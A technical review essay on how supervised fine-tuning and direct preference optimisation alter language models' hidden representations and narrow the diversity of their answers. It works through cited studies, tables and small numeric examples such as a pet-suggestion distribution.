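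We can learn little about output diversity from these tests. Qi and colleagues sampled at temperature 0, so the model always picked its most probable token. A change that only made that token more probable would not affect the scores.

### Where in the model does fine-tuning act?

Hidden states give more direct evidence than weights. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their SFT versions at every layer. They used Mistral 7B and four sizes of OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, because developers had released versions with SFT and no later training. They ran test questions, instructions and encyclopedia text through both versions of each model.

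The effective rank followed nearly the same curve through the layers in the base and SFT versions. It was highest across the middle layers and fell sharply in the last fifth. Any change SFT made to the rank was therefore small compared with the differences between layers.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two versions directly and found that the change was concentrated in the final layers. In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The distance between the two versions' average hidden states was below 1 in most layers but passed 12 in the last five. They also fine-tuned models themselves and tracked the weights of the attention modules, the parts of each layer that combine information from different tokens. In the 13-billion-parameter model, these weights changed about twice as much in the final layer as in the early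 ones.

The top layers, where SFT changed the representations most, also form the model's prediction of the next token. Zhao and colleagues read a prediction directly from each layer of the 32-billion-parameter model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy was below 5% for the first 50 layers and climbed above 60% within the last 14.

A CKA of 0.98 shows that SFT left the broad arrangement of texts intact through most of the model, but this measure could miss changes in directions along which the representations vary less.

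Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, studied a different part of the model, the feed-forward network in each layer, which expands the hidden state into a much wider vector, transforms it and shrinks it again. Kim counted the directions needed to reconstruct the wide vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to the originals, then divided that count by the vectors' width. This ratio varied a good deal between layers, and in most of the 58 models it was highest in the middle layers.

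Kim measured how unevenly the layers use their width by taking the standard deviation of these shares across layers. In four pairs of Qwen models, the standard deviation differed by 1.0% to 9.4% before and after post-training. It changed much more during the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, when it fell 53% from its peak.

However, the number of directions can change while the standard deviation stays the same, as it would if every layer needed an extra tenth of its width. When Kim switched from English to Chinese text for Qwen3 8B, the average share rose by 0.064 while the pattern across layers hardly changed. Kim's results therefore show that the contrast between layers mostly survives post-training in Qwen models, but the number of directions could have generally risen or fallen.

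Kim also found an exception, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters whose standard deviation was 26% lower than its base model's. DeepSeek had trained this model, like the earlier exception, on R1's answers. Training on a stronger model's answers is called distillation, and the two exceptions suggest that heavy distillation can alter a model's internal structure in ways that lighter fine-tuning doesn't.

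### When fine-tuning lowers the rank

The clearest report of contraction is by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen2.5 1.5B four successive rounds of SFT and measured its representations after each round on the same set of prompts and answers. They then added a short "refresh" with general instructions. The table gives effective rank as a share of the number of dimensions, and CKA with the starting model.

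| After this round | Effective rank | CKA | Entropy of the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.74 | 1.00 | 4.34 |
| General instructions | 0.71 | 0.93 | 4.12 |
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 0.86 | 3.88 |
| Code | 0.63 | 0.80 | 3.74 |
| Safety | 0.58 | 0.72 | 3.21 |
| Refresh | 0.64 | 0.78 | 3.67 |

Most of the total fall in rank, from 0.74 to 0.58, came from the three narrower rounds. The round of general instructions, which is the closest to ordinary SFT such as Tülu's, lowered the rank only from 0.74 to 0.71. The rank rose again during the refresh, which was also SFT. The effect of SFT in this experiment therefore depended on the data and on the state of the model beforehand.

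Liu and colleagues also adapted each model to a new task after every round, with a small fixed amount of training. The score on the new task fell from 71.0 for the starting model to 60.7 after the safety round, then recovered to 65.2 after the refresh. They take this as a sign that a model with a lower rank learns new things less easily. But the rank, the CKA and the number of rounds all changed together, so we can't tell from these figures whether the rank was responsible.

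The whole paper warrants caution. None of its tables gives error bars, although the plan called for repeated runs. Liu and colleagues report one effective rank per round and don't identify the layer. Several tables resemble a research proposal, listing the evidence that would be needed or the result expected from a check. If they used natural logarithms, the reported entropy of 4.34 corresponds to about 77 equally likely next tokens, which seems far too many for a competent model reading mathematics and code. They also write that preference optimisation makes hidden states point in more similar directions, but their tables contain no figures for this.

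They suggest that the effective rank falls because each round of training may move the hidden states along the same few directions, so the variance along those directions keeps growing. This is more likely because they trained with LoRA, which saves memory by restricting the change in each weight matrix to a small number of directions (16 here). The overlap they measured between the directions used in different rounds rose from 0.24 after the general round to 0.51 after the safety round. Their design included a run without LoRA, but its results aren't in the tables.

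In ordinary post-training, the overlap seems to be much smaller. Qi and colleagues compared the weight changes from SFT with those from the DPO or reinforcement learning that followed, looking only at how each step mixed the original directions. The two sets of changes were nearly at right angles, and in 6 of the 12 cases the later step slightly reversed the earlier one. Their score differs from the one Liu and colleagues used, and they didn't compare successive rounds of SFT. If this result is typical, the fall Liu and colleagues reported may be particular to repeated, narrow fine-tuning with LoRA.

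### Can the different results all be right?

The three studies that report effective rank calculated it from different vectors:

| Study | Vectors | Subtracts the average vector? | Rank during SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Last token, last layer | Yes | Rises |
| Zhao and colleagues | Average over all tokens, every layer | No | Almost unchanged |
| Liu and colleagues | Individual tokens | Yes | Falls over four rounds, then rises |

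Li and Zhao may disagree partly because of which layers they examined. Li and colleagues looked only at the last layer, and Zhao and colleagues found most of the change in the last few layers. A real rise in the last layer would be a small part of a curve covering all the layers.

Averaging over tokens could also hide a change. A token's hidden state partly reflects the subject of the whole text and partly what should come next at that point. Averaging over 256 tokens preserves the information about the subject but largely cancels the parts specific to each token. If those parts are independent of one another, averaging divides their variance by 256. SFT could therefore change them considerably without much effect on the averaged vectors.

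Subtracting the average vector from the hidden states can greatly change their effective rank. Suppose that the hidden states vary equally in three directions and share a large average vector, at right angles to those directions, that accounts for 99% of their mean squared length. The effective rank is 3 with the average subtracted and 1.07 without. If fine-tuning then doubles the number of directions to six, the effective rank rises to 6 with the subtraction but only to 1.08 without it.

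Zhao and colleagues' formula for effective rank doesn't include this subtraction, although their formula for CKA does. In the last layers of their models, the effective rank is very low and the largest singular value of the hidden-state matrix is very high, which is what a large shared vector would produce. Two nearly identical curves in those layers are therefore weak evidence that SFT left the spread unchanged.

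The choice of texts may also matter, since fine-tuning may affect representations of chats and web passages differently. Li and colleagues say they used web passages for their pretraining measurements but don't say which texts they used for post-training. Zhao and colleagues used test questions and other benchmark text, and Liu and colleagues used prompts with fixed answers.

These differences could explain why Li and Zhao disagree, but they explain little of the disagreement between Li and Liu, who both subtracted the average and looked at individual tokens. Differences in training are the more likely reason there, since one used full-scale SFT on a broad mixture of data and the other used successive narrow rounds with LoRA on a much smaller model. Kulkarni and colleagues found that batch size and weight decay affect the rank of the output matrix, which is another reason to expect differences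 between training recipes.

A fairly small experiment would show how much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. The Allen Institute for AI has released separate versions of OLMo 2 7B from after pretraining, SFT, DPO and RLVR. Researchers could run the same 15,000 passages and a similar number of chat prompts through each version, and calculate the effective rank in all three ways.

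Current evidence suggests that effective rank rises during both SFT and DPO in Tülu 3.1 8B. The evidence that this holds for most models is weak, particularly for DPO, because neither Zhao and colleagues nor the tables in Liu and colleagues' paper cover DPO.

### How text can narrow while the rank stays the same

Even if effective rank rises in most models, their answers needn't become more varied. Text can become much more predictable with no change in effective rank.

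Adding the same vector $c$ to a model's final hidden states for every text in a set also shifts their mean by $c$, so the hidden states are unchanged after subtracting the mean. The covariance matrix, effective rank, decay exponent and participation ratio therefore stay the same, and the CKA between the old and new hidden states is exactly 1.

The scores for the next token do change:

$$z' = W(h + c) = Wh + Wc$$

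$W$ is now the matrix that turns a hidden state into one score per token. The term $Wc$ is a fixed list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the model adds it to the scores whatever the prompt. If $b_i$ is the number for token $i$, the new probabilities are

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i \, e^{b_i}}{\sum_j p_j \, e^{b_j}}$$

Suppose a model begins a story with "Once", "The", "In" or "Dr", with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The effective number of openings, calculated from the entropy, is 3.6. If $b$ is 3 for "Once" and 0 for the others, the probability of "Once" rises to 93% and the effective number falls to 1.4, but every measure of centred spread stays the same.

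(Most models rescale the hidden state to a standard size just before multiplying it by $W$. The argument applies to the vector after this rescaling. A constant that enters earlier can change the spread, because the rescaling then affects different texts by different amounts.)

A constant shift favours the same tokens for every prompt, so it could produce stock openings and phrases, but it can't make every answer more predictable. If the model answers a question with "Paris" with a probability of 97% and "Once" with 1%, the same shift would raise "Once" to 17% and lower "Paris" to 81%, making the answer less predictable.

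For every prompt, making the hidden states $s$ times as long has the same effect as dividing the sampling temperature by $s$, because it multiplies every score by $s$. Doubling the vectors, for example, is equivalent to sampling at temperature 0.5. The effective rank doesn't change, because all the variances grow by the same factor, $s^2$, and so keep the same shares.

A model's effective rank could rise even as its text becomes much more predictable. This would happen if all its hidden states doubled in length and some of them also moved slightly in new directions.

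Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model explore different solutions. After RLVR had lowered the rank, their model solved more problems from a mathematics competition than the DPO version when each had 16 attempts, but fewer when each had 256. However, the comparison covers only RLVR, which could have sharpened the model's probabilities directly and lowered the rank as a separate effect.

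Real models show some signs of shifting and scaling in these ways. The average hidden state in Zhao and colleagues' largest model moved by more than 12 in the last five layers, while CKA, which ignores a constant shift, stayed at 0.94 or above. A change that was largely common to all texts would produce this pattern. The hidden states also get longer in the last layers, though, so it's hard to tell how large a distance of 12 is. Qi and colleagues describe work by He and Cao, who found that post-training multiplies a model's singular values by nearly the same factor and compared this scaling to a change in temperature.

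Neither finding shows that a shift or a change of scale made any model's text less varied. One could test the shift by subtracting the average difference between the SFT and base models' final hidden states from those of the SFT model, then sampling answers again. If this restored much of the lost variety, the shift would be an important cause. If it restored little, the cause would have to lie in changes that differ from prompt to prompt.

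## Why does supervised fine-tuning make answers more alike?

In theory, a model that fits its tuning data perfectly gives answers exactly as varied as that data. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the share of the example answers to a prompt $x$ that are $y$, and $q(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to $y$. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, write the average SFT loss for the prompt as

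$$-\sum_y p \log q \;=\; \sum_y p \log \frac{p}{q} \;+\; H(p)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the examples, so training can't change it. The other term is the forward KL divergence from the data to the model. It is zero only if $q$ equals $p$, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for any of the example answers approaches zero. A model therefore can't reach a low loss by dropping some of the examples. Researchers call forward KL "mode-covering" for this reason, and it seems an unlikely cause of narrower answers.

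However, $p$ describes the tuning data, which usually contains very few of the good answers to a prompt. Any probability the model gives to an answer outside the data raises the loss.

### One example answer per prompt

Suppose a base model responds to "suggest a pet for a small flat" with one of three reasonable answers: "a cat" half the time, "a hamster" 30% of the time and "a goldfish" 20% of the time. If the only example in the data is "a hamster", the loss for this prompt is $-\log q(\text{hamster})$, which is lowest when the model answers "a hamster" every time. If the data contains each answer once, the loss is lowest when each has a probability of one third. The same loss can therefore narrow the answers or broaden them, as a perfect fit to the single example reduces the effective number of answers from 2.8 to 1, while a perfect fit to all three raises it to 3.

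Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, worked out how the narrowing happens, in a simplified model where every option has its own raw score. Each training step raises the example's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other score in proportion to that option's probability. Training on "a hamster" with a step size of 1 gives:

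| | Cat | Hamster | Goldfish | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 |
| After 1 step | 28% | 56% | 15% | 2.6 |
| After 5 steps | 8% | 87% | 5% | 1.6 |

"A cat" loses a larger share of its probability than "a goldfish" does because it started out more probable. A nonsense answer with a probability of 0.001% would keep almost the same score. So training lowers the score most for the alternatives that pretraining had made most probable, and it has no natural stopping point before their probabilities reach zero.

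In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 14 language models. The models gave most of the probability to a few valid continuations and spread the rest over a long tail of valid and invalid ones. Training stages other than supervised fine-tuning could also produce this pattern.

According to *SED-SFT* (2026), fine-tuning should not preserve diversity on every token, because some tokens have only one sensible value and spreading probability across alternatives there may lower accuracy.

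Real models also use the same weights for all prompts instead of keeping separate scores for each one. They are often trained on each example only once or a few times, so they mostly learn what the answers to similar prompts have in common. If the recommended pet in the training data is a hamster for a small flat and a cat for a small house, a model that hasn't memorised either example may keep both answers likely for both prompts. Training on one answer per prompt should therefore reduce diversity most when the same examples are repeated many times, or when the answers to similar prompts resemble each other.

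### Many answers per prompt

Opinion surveys are a good test because many people answer the same question. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small instruction-tuned models to answer three large surveys as members of particular demographic groups. They computed the chance that two answers from the model match and divided it by the chance that two people in the group give the same answer. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as the people's, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the people do.

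Before this training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After roughly 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of 1 on every survey. Skobelev and colleagues repeated the experiment with people's solutions to programming problems, where the models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64. SFT moved every ratio closer to 1, so it made some models more varied and others less varied.

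Small datasets could still do harm. The model that began closest to human variety reached a ratio of 2.22 on one survey early in training, before recovering. Random error is one reason this can happen. Suppose people split evenly on a question, and small samples lead one model to a 60–40 split and another to 40–60. The two models' splits average to an even one, but two answers from the same model match 52% of the time, compared with 50% for two people's answers.

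Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap between the model's matching probability and the data's can't exceed the square root of the forward KL divergence. This bound is useful for a choice between a few survey options, but much weaker for long answers. For example, a divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over 200 tokens, which gives a bound of about 1.4. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1.4 rules nothing out.

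A model can also generate its own varied examples. The method in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) has a model write several solutions to a problem, with its earlier attempts visible so that it can avoid repeating them. Ordinary SFT then trains the model on each solution, whether or not it is correct, as if the model had written it independently. The model's solutions became more varied on three code benchmarks, and it solved more problems when given several attempts. Because the method uses the usual loss, this is good evidence that the examples matter at least as much as the loss.

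The kind of variety in the training examples also matters. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes SFT on several answers per prompt that differ in wording but must all mean the same thing. Such data trains a model to phrase an idea in more ways, but not to offer different ideas.

### When other models write the examples

Developers increasingly use language models to write their tuning data. If one model writes all the answers, the answers are likely to share patterns, and a model tuned on them can learn those patterns even if it never memorises an example.

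In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had twelve language models write new answers to the prompts in Dolly, a set of about 15,000 prompts with answers written by people. On a scale where 100 means no overlap in wording between answers, the human answers scored 89 and the models' answers 80. The models' answers were also about three times as long, which may explain some of the overlap. Meaning varied almost as much among the models' answers as among the human ones, with average embedding distances of 0.95 and 0.97 respectively.

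Some variety may have been lost before training began, because Schaffelder and Gatt generated the training answers at a temperature of 0.7. If a teacher model gives three one-token answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time at a temperature of 1, it gives them about 57%, 28% and 15% of the time at 0.7. A student model that fits the data perfectly learns the narrower distribution.

They then fine-tuned two instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models on answers from one model, from four models or from people. They measured the effect with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Here, higher perplexity means that the original Llama model assigns lower probability to the tuned model's text.

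| Source of the tuning answers | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| One model | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

(The teachers were in the same size class as the model they taught.)

Schaffelder and Gatt conclude that using several teachers reduces the narrowing. The table alone doesn't establish this, because in both columns the single teacher was the same model they were tuning. The low perplexity might therefore come from training on its own answers rather than from having only one teacher. Tuning Llama on answers from Qwen alone would separate these two explanations. Perplexity also measures unfamiliarity more directly than variety, since a model that always gave the same answer in Qwen's style could still have high perplexity under Llama. The measurements of wording are more relevant, and they also showed more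 variety with several teachers.

Karouzos and colleagues compared Olmo 3 models tuned on narrower and broader data, and the breadth of the data also seems to affect how alike the models' answers are.

### Rare patterns and forgotten ones

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) proposes two further causes: the model neglects rare patterns in the tuning data, and it forgets patterns from pretraining that the tuning data doesn't contain.

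Forward KL penalises a model for giving too little probability to rare patterns, but the penalty can be tiny. Suppose 2% of the stories in the data take the form of a letter, and the model writes letters only 0.5% of the time. Correcting this would lower the average loss by 0.013 per story, while the total loss for a story of a few hundred tokens may be in the hundreds. A short training run can easily end before the model has learned the rare form properly.

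For patterns missing from the data, there is no penalty at all. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, studied a model that gives old kinds of answers with probability $\beta$ and new kinds with probability $1-\beta$. If the data contains only new kinds, and the two don't overlap, the forward KL divergence is

$$\log \frac{1}{1-\beta} + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, q_{\text{new}})$$

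where $p_{\text{new}}$ and $q_{\text{new}}$ are the data's and the model's distributions over the new kinds. The expression is lowest at $\beta = 0$, even if the model already represents both kinds perfectly. Mixing old examples into the data changes this: if they make up 10% of it, the best $\beta$ is 0.1.

Forward KL is thought to preserve old behaviour partly because of results from models that are too simple. Chen and colleagues simulated a model whose distribution had only one peak, which it had to move or stretch to cover a new target. In that model, forward KL preserved more of the old behaviour than reverse KL, which weights the divergence by the model's probabilities, as reinforcement learning does. When the model had two peaks, forward KL took probability from the old peak to cover the new target, while reverse KL left the old peak mostly unchanged. A language model is more like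 the two-peaked model because it can give many kinds of answer.

In experiments with Llama and Qwen models, Chen and colleagues also found that SFT reduced accuracy on unrelated tasks more than reinforcement learning did. *RL's Razor* (2025) traces such losses to how far training moves the model's distribution from the base model's on the new task, regardless of the training method. Both papers measure forgetting by performance on other tasks, which can miss a loss of variety. For example, a model may still be able to write a letter but never write a story in the form of one.

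### How much variety do models lose?

Klypa and Cherednichenko measured the change in six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Mistral NeMo, OLMo 2 and Pythia had only been pretrained. The other three were Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Phi-4, and both Qwen3 and Phi-4 showed signs of earlier safety training. They fine-tuned each model with ordinary cross-entropy for one pass over either Alpaca or UltraFeedback. Alpaca has about 52,000 instructions with model-written answers. From UltraFeedback they used 57,400 prompts, each with only its best-rated answer.

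The models then wrote ten endings to each of 100 short stories and ten answers to each of 129 short prompts, at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.9. The table gives Self-BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how much the wording of the ten answers overlaps. Higher scores mean less variety.

| Model | Stories: before | Alpaca | UltraFeedback | Prompts: before | Alpaca | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
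| Mistral NeMo 12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 26.9 | 12.7 | 44.5 | 45.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 13.9 | 45.0 | 43.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 8.4 | 35.9 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 44.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 25.6 | 31.5 | 44.9 | 44.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 24.4 | 17.6 | 46.6 | 48.0 |

In the five models other than Qwen3, overlap roughly doubled on the stories and rose by a factor of 2.6 to 4.3 on the prompts. Qwen3 started with much more overlap than the rest, and tuning on Alpaca slightly reduced its overlap on the stories. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute this to Qwen3's earlier training, since it kept producing step-by-step reasoning even without being asked to.

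All the models were trained for a single pass over the data, so memorising individual answers through repetition can't explain the change. The models more likely learned patterns shared by many of the examples.

Some of the lost variety was just incoherence. A larger language model rated the quality of the stories from 0 to 5, and after tuning on Alpaca the average rose from 3.9 to 4.8 for Mistral NeMo and from 2.9 to 3.7 for Pythia. Incoherent endings share few phrases with each other, so having fewer of them raises Self-BLEU. Self-BLEU also ignores meaning, so it doesn't show how much the ideas narrowed along with the wording.

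Klypa and Cherednichenko trained small LoRA adapters on compressed models to save memory. When they repeated the Alpaca run on an uncompressed Llama model, the overlap was almost the same on the stories (23.2) and higher on the prompts (52.7), so compression didn't cause the effect. They also tuned three mathematics models on 100,000 problems from NuminaMath, and tested the general models on NoveltyBench. Those experiments only compare training losses with each other and don't include scores from before tuning, so they can't show how much variety SFT removed.

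The evidence for their two causes is indirect. A loss designed to limit forgetting, called GEM, and another that emphasises poorly predicted tokens both left answers more varied than cross-entropy did. But Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that GEM is equivalent to cross-entropy with a built-in temperature, so it would flatten the model's probabilities whatever had made them too concentrated. GEM and cross-entropy also gave similar accuracy on factual tests, which suggests that losing factual knowledge doesn't make the answers more alike.

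They describe the drop in diversity as inherent to standard SFT. This fairly describes the common practice of training on one polished answer per prompt. It is too strong if it refers to the loss function, because training with the same function made most of the survey models more varied.

### The effect of the chat template

The tuned models in that comparison also received their prompts in an instruction template, while the base models continued the stories without one. The table therefore combines the effect of training with any effect of the template.

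A chat template is the fixed text that software puts around a user's message, including markers for where each speaker's turn begins. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared five tuned models' answers to the same requests with and without their templates. Across nine tasks, answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. One model wrote 1,024 news headlines, and nearly all were about science with the template, but they also covered sport, health and politics without it.

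One of the five was the version of Tülu 3 8B released after SFT, so preference tuning can't explain its result. When Yun and colleagues removed the template, the average embedding distance between the endings it wrote for a set of short stories rose from 0.39 to 0.56. In the models where they tried replacing the special markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", this recovered only part of the variety.

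One explanation is that the template acts as a cue for the behaviour learned during SFT, and that without it the model partly returns to its earlier behaviour. Yun and colleagues' accuracy scores for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned themselves, fit this well:

| Test | Base model | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.2% | 39.4% | 23.9% |
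| IFEval (following instructions) | 18.0% | 30.9% | 16.5% |
| WebQuestions (facts) | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.9% |
| WSC273 (what a pronoun refers to) | 81.7% | 74.0% | 79.1% |

Removing the template brought the tuned model's performance close to the base model's on all four tests except MMLU, whether this helped or hurt. On MMLU, tuning lowered the score from 54% to 49%, and removing the template didn't restore it. If the explanation is right, much of the base model's variety survives SFT but rarely appears in ordinary chats.

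The template's tokens are the same in every chat, so part of their effect might come from a constant shift in the final hidden states, but Yun and colleagues didn't measure hidden states.

Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama model on the same data with no template at all. This model kept the gains in mathematics and instruction-following, scoring 43.6% and 31.4%. On the short stories, its embedding distance was 0.40. The model tuned with the template had a distance of 0.36 when prompted with the template and 0.47 when prompted without it. So for stories, most of the narrowing seems to come from the tuning examples, and the template mainly triggers it. But on questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the model tuned without a template had a distance of 0.72, compared with 0.50 for the model tuned and prompted with it.

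## Why does direct preference optimisation make answers more alike?

DPO usually starts from the SFT model, so any reduction in diversity from SFT carries over. The objective behind the DPO loss can reduce diversity further, even if training works perfectly.

The best possible model for that goal multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Take the model that suggests a cat, a hamster or a goldfish as a pet for a small flat. Suppose that the cat has a reward of 1.0, the other two have 0.8, and $\beta$ is 0.1:

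| | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × $e^{r/\beta}$ | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 1.0 | 11,013 | 0.88 |
| Hamster | 0.3 | 0.8 | 894 | 0.07 |
| Goldfish | 0.2 | 0.8 | 596 | 0.05 |

The effective number of answers falls from 2.80 to 1.56.

A reward gap of 0.2 is small. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the chance of a rater choosing one answer over another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards (the Bradley–Terry model), and $\sigma(0.2)$ is 0.55. So if raters prefer the cat to the hamster only 55% of the time, the best model suggests a cat about twelve times as often as a hamster. In terms of $p$, the share of raters who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, the optimum is

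$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. When $\beta$ is 1, it leaves them unchanged, and the effective number of pets falls only to 2.69.

The optimum doesn't have to be narrow. If raters slightly prefer the goldfish instead, with the same rewards and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the model suggests a goldfish 65% of the time and the effective number is 2.4. At a $\beta$ of about 0.22, the model suggests the goldfish and the cat equally often, and the effective number rises to 2.9, above its starting value. So narrowing is worst when raters prefer the answers that the model already gives most often.

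### What carries over from reinforcement learning

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analysed the same optimum for reinforcement learning. They point out that with a $\beta$ of 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two equally likely answers about $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other. (With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the same gap makes it 2.7 times as probable.)

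*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this kind of optimum avoids collapse, because every answer that the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. The proof is correct, but that probability can be as small as one in $10^{43}$, and an answer that unlikely would not appear in practice. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure towards collapse comes from maximising the average reward, and the KL penalty only counteracts it. This fits the formula, in which all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward as $\beta$ approaches zero.

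If several good answers have equal rewards, the ratios between their probabilities stay the same as in the reference model, whatever $\beta$ is. Suppose the reference model also suggests a horse 10% of the time, and the other three pets have 45%, 27% and 18%. A very low reward for the horse raises them to 50%, 30% and 20%. The goldfish becomes slightly more likely, but it's still two-fifths as likely as the cat. If SFT has already cut the goldfish's share to 5%, equal rewards won't restore its earlier share.

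The optimum keeps all the variety that the reference model had among its good answers, so "designed to collapse" is too strong for this case. One experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues also suggests that the training process can narrow the answers further than the optimum does. They rewarded a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters for writing either 1 or 2. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up writing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. The optimum preserves the starting ratio, so it can't explain a run that ends with only 2s.

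The effect was milder in their test on creative prompts. Two standard reinforcement learning methods lowered a smaller Qwen model's semantic diversity from 0.220 to about 0.19. The number of distinct answers hardly changed, and lexical diversity rose.

The formulas apply to DPO because Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from the same goal. The experiments don't apply directly, because in reinforcement learning the model keeps sampling its own answers and a reward function scores each one, whereas standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, often with a single judgement per pair. If 55 out of 100 raters choose the cat over the hamster, the DPO loss is lowest at a reward gap of 0.2. If a single rater chooses the cat, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, for any value of $\beta$. The length of training and the influence of other, similar pairs then limit the gap.

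The loss for the cat and the hamster depends only on how the ratio between their probabilities has changed, so it's the same whether the goldfish's probability ends up at 40% or 0.04%. The probabilities of answers outside the preference pairs depend on how training changes the model's weights.

### Pushing down an unlikely answer

Each DPO step changes the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

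The terms in the bracket push the probability of the preferred answer $y_w$ up and that of the rejected answer $y_l$ down. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ weakens both pushes as the model learns to separate the two answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this factor, training could make the model's text degenerate.

The implicit rewards $\hat r$ measure change since the start of DPO, so the factor begins at 0.5 for every pair, even if the model would almost never have written the rejected answer. The factor also falls slowly, because the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has to grow enormously before the loss gets small. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which is about models that take both images and text, calls rejected answers that the model was already very unlikely to write "easy negatives" and concludes that the factor often doesn't restrain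 the push enough.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out what a push down does to all the other options. In a simplified model with a separate score for each option, a step of size 1 lowers the rejected option's score by one minus its probability, and raises every other score by that option's own probability. This is the SFT step in reverse, and it helps the most probable option most. Suppose that the model suggests a snake 1% of the time and training repeatedly pushes the snake down:

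| | Cat | Hamster | Goldfish | Snake | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 30% | 19% | 1% | 2.9 |
| After 1 step | 56% | 28% | 16% | 0.3% | 2.7 |
| After 5 steps | 91% | 6% | 2% | under 0.01% | 1.4 |

The probability of the cat answer rose by 41 percentage points. At most one of those points could have come from the snake answer, which started at only 1%. Nearly all of the increase came from the hamster and goldfish answers, which nobody had rejected.

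Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They proved that the rejected option always loses probability and that the most probable of the other options always gains. The rest tend to lose probability when the distribution is already concentrated on a few options, and they lose more when the rejected option was already unlikely. If training lowers the probability of the hamster instead of the snake, one step raises the cat to 68% but leaves the goldfish at 19%.

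The proof covers only the push down, and in this simple model the push up would cancel the side effects. If raters prefer the cat to the snake, a full DPO step raises the cat's score, lowers the snake's by the same amount, and leaves the other two scores unchanged. Real answers are different because they soon diverge. Once one answer has begun "Dr Osei kept" and the other "A doctor went", the model computes a separate next-token distribution for each, and the push down acts directly on only one of them. Training on each answer still has some effect on the other because they share the same weights. Ren and Sutherland left the details of this interaction for later work.

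Their experiments suggest that squeezing happens in language models. They trained Pythia and Qwen models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 preference pairs. During training they tracked the probabilities of many texts for each prompt, including the preferred and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, answers to other prompts and random strings of words. All of these eventually became less probable during DPO.

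To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answers. The average total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, so the model was putting much more probability on its top choice. For comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the preferred answers themselves from about −130 to −90.

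More certainty about the next token should make answers less varied, but Ren and Sutherland didn't sample several answers to a prompt, so they didn't measure output diversity. Eight passes is also a lot of training, and in their comparisons the model did better after four passes than after six.

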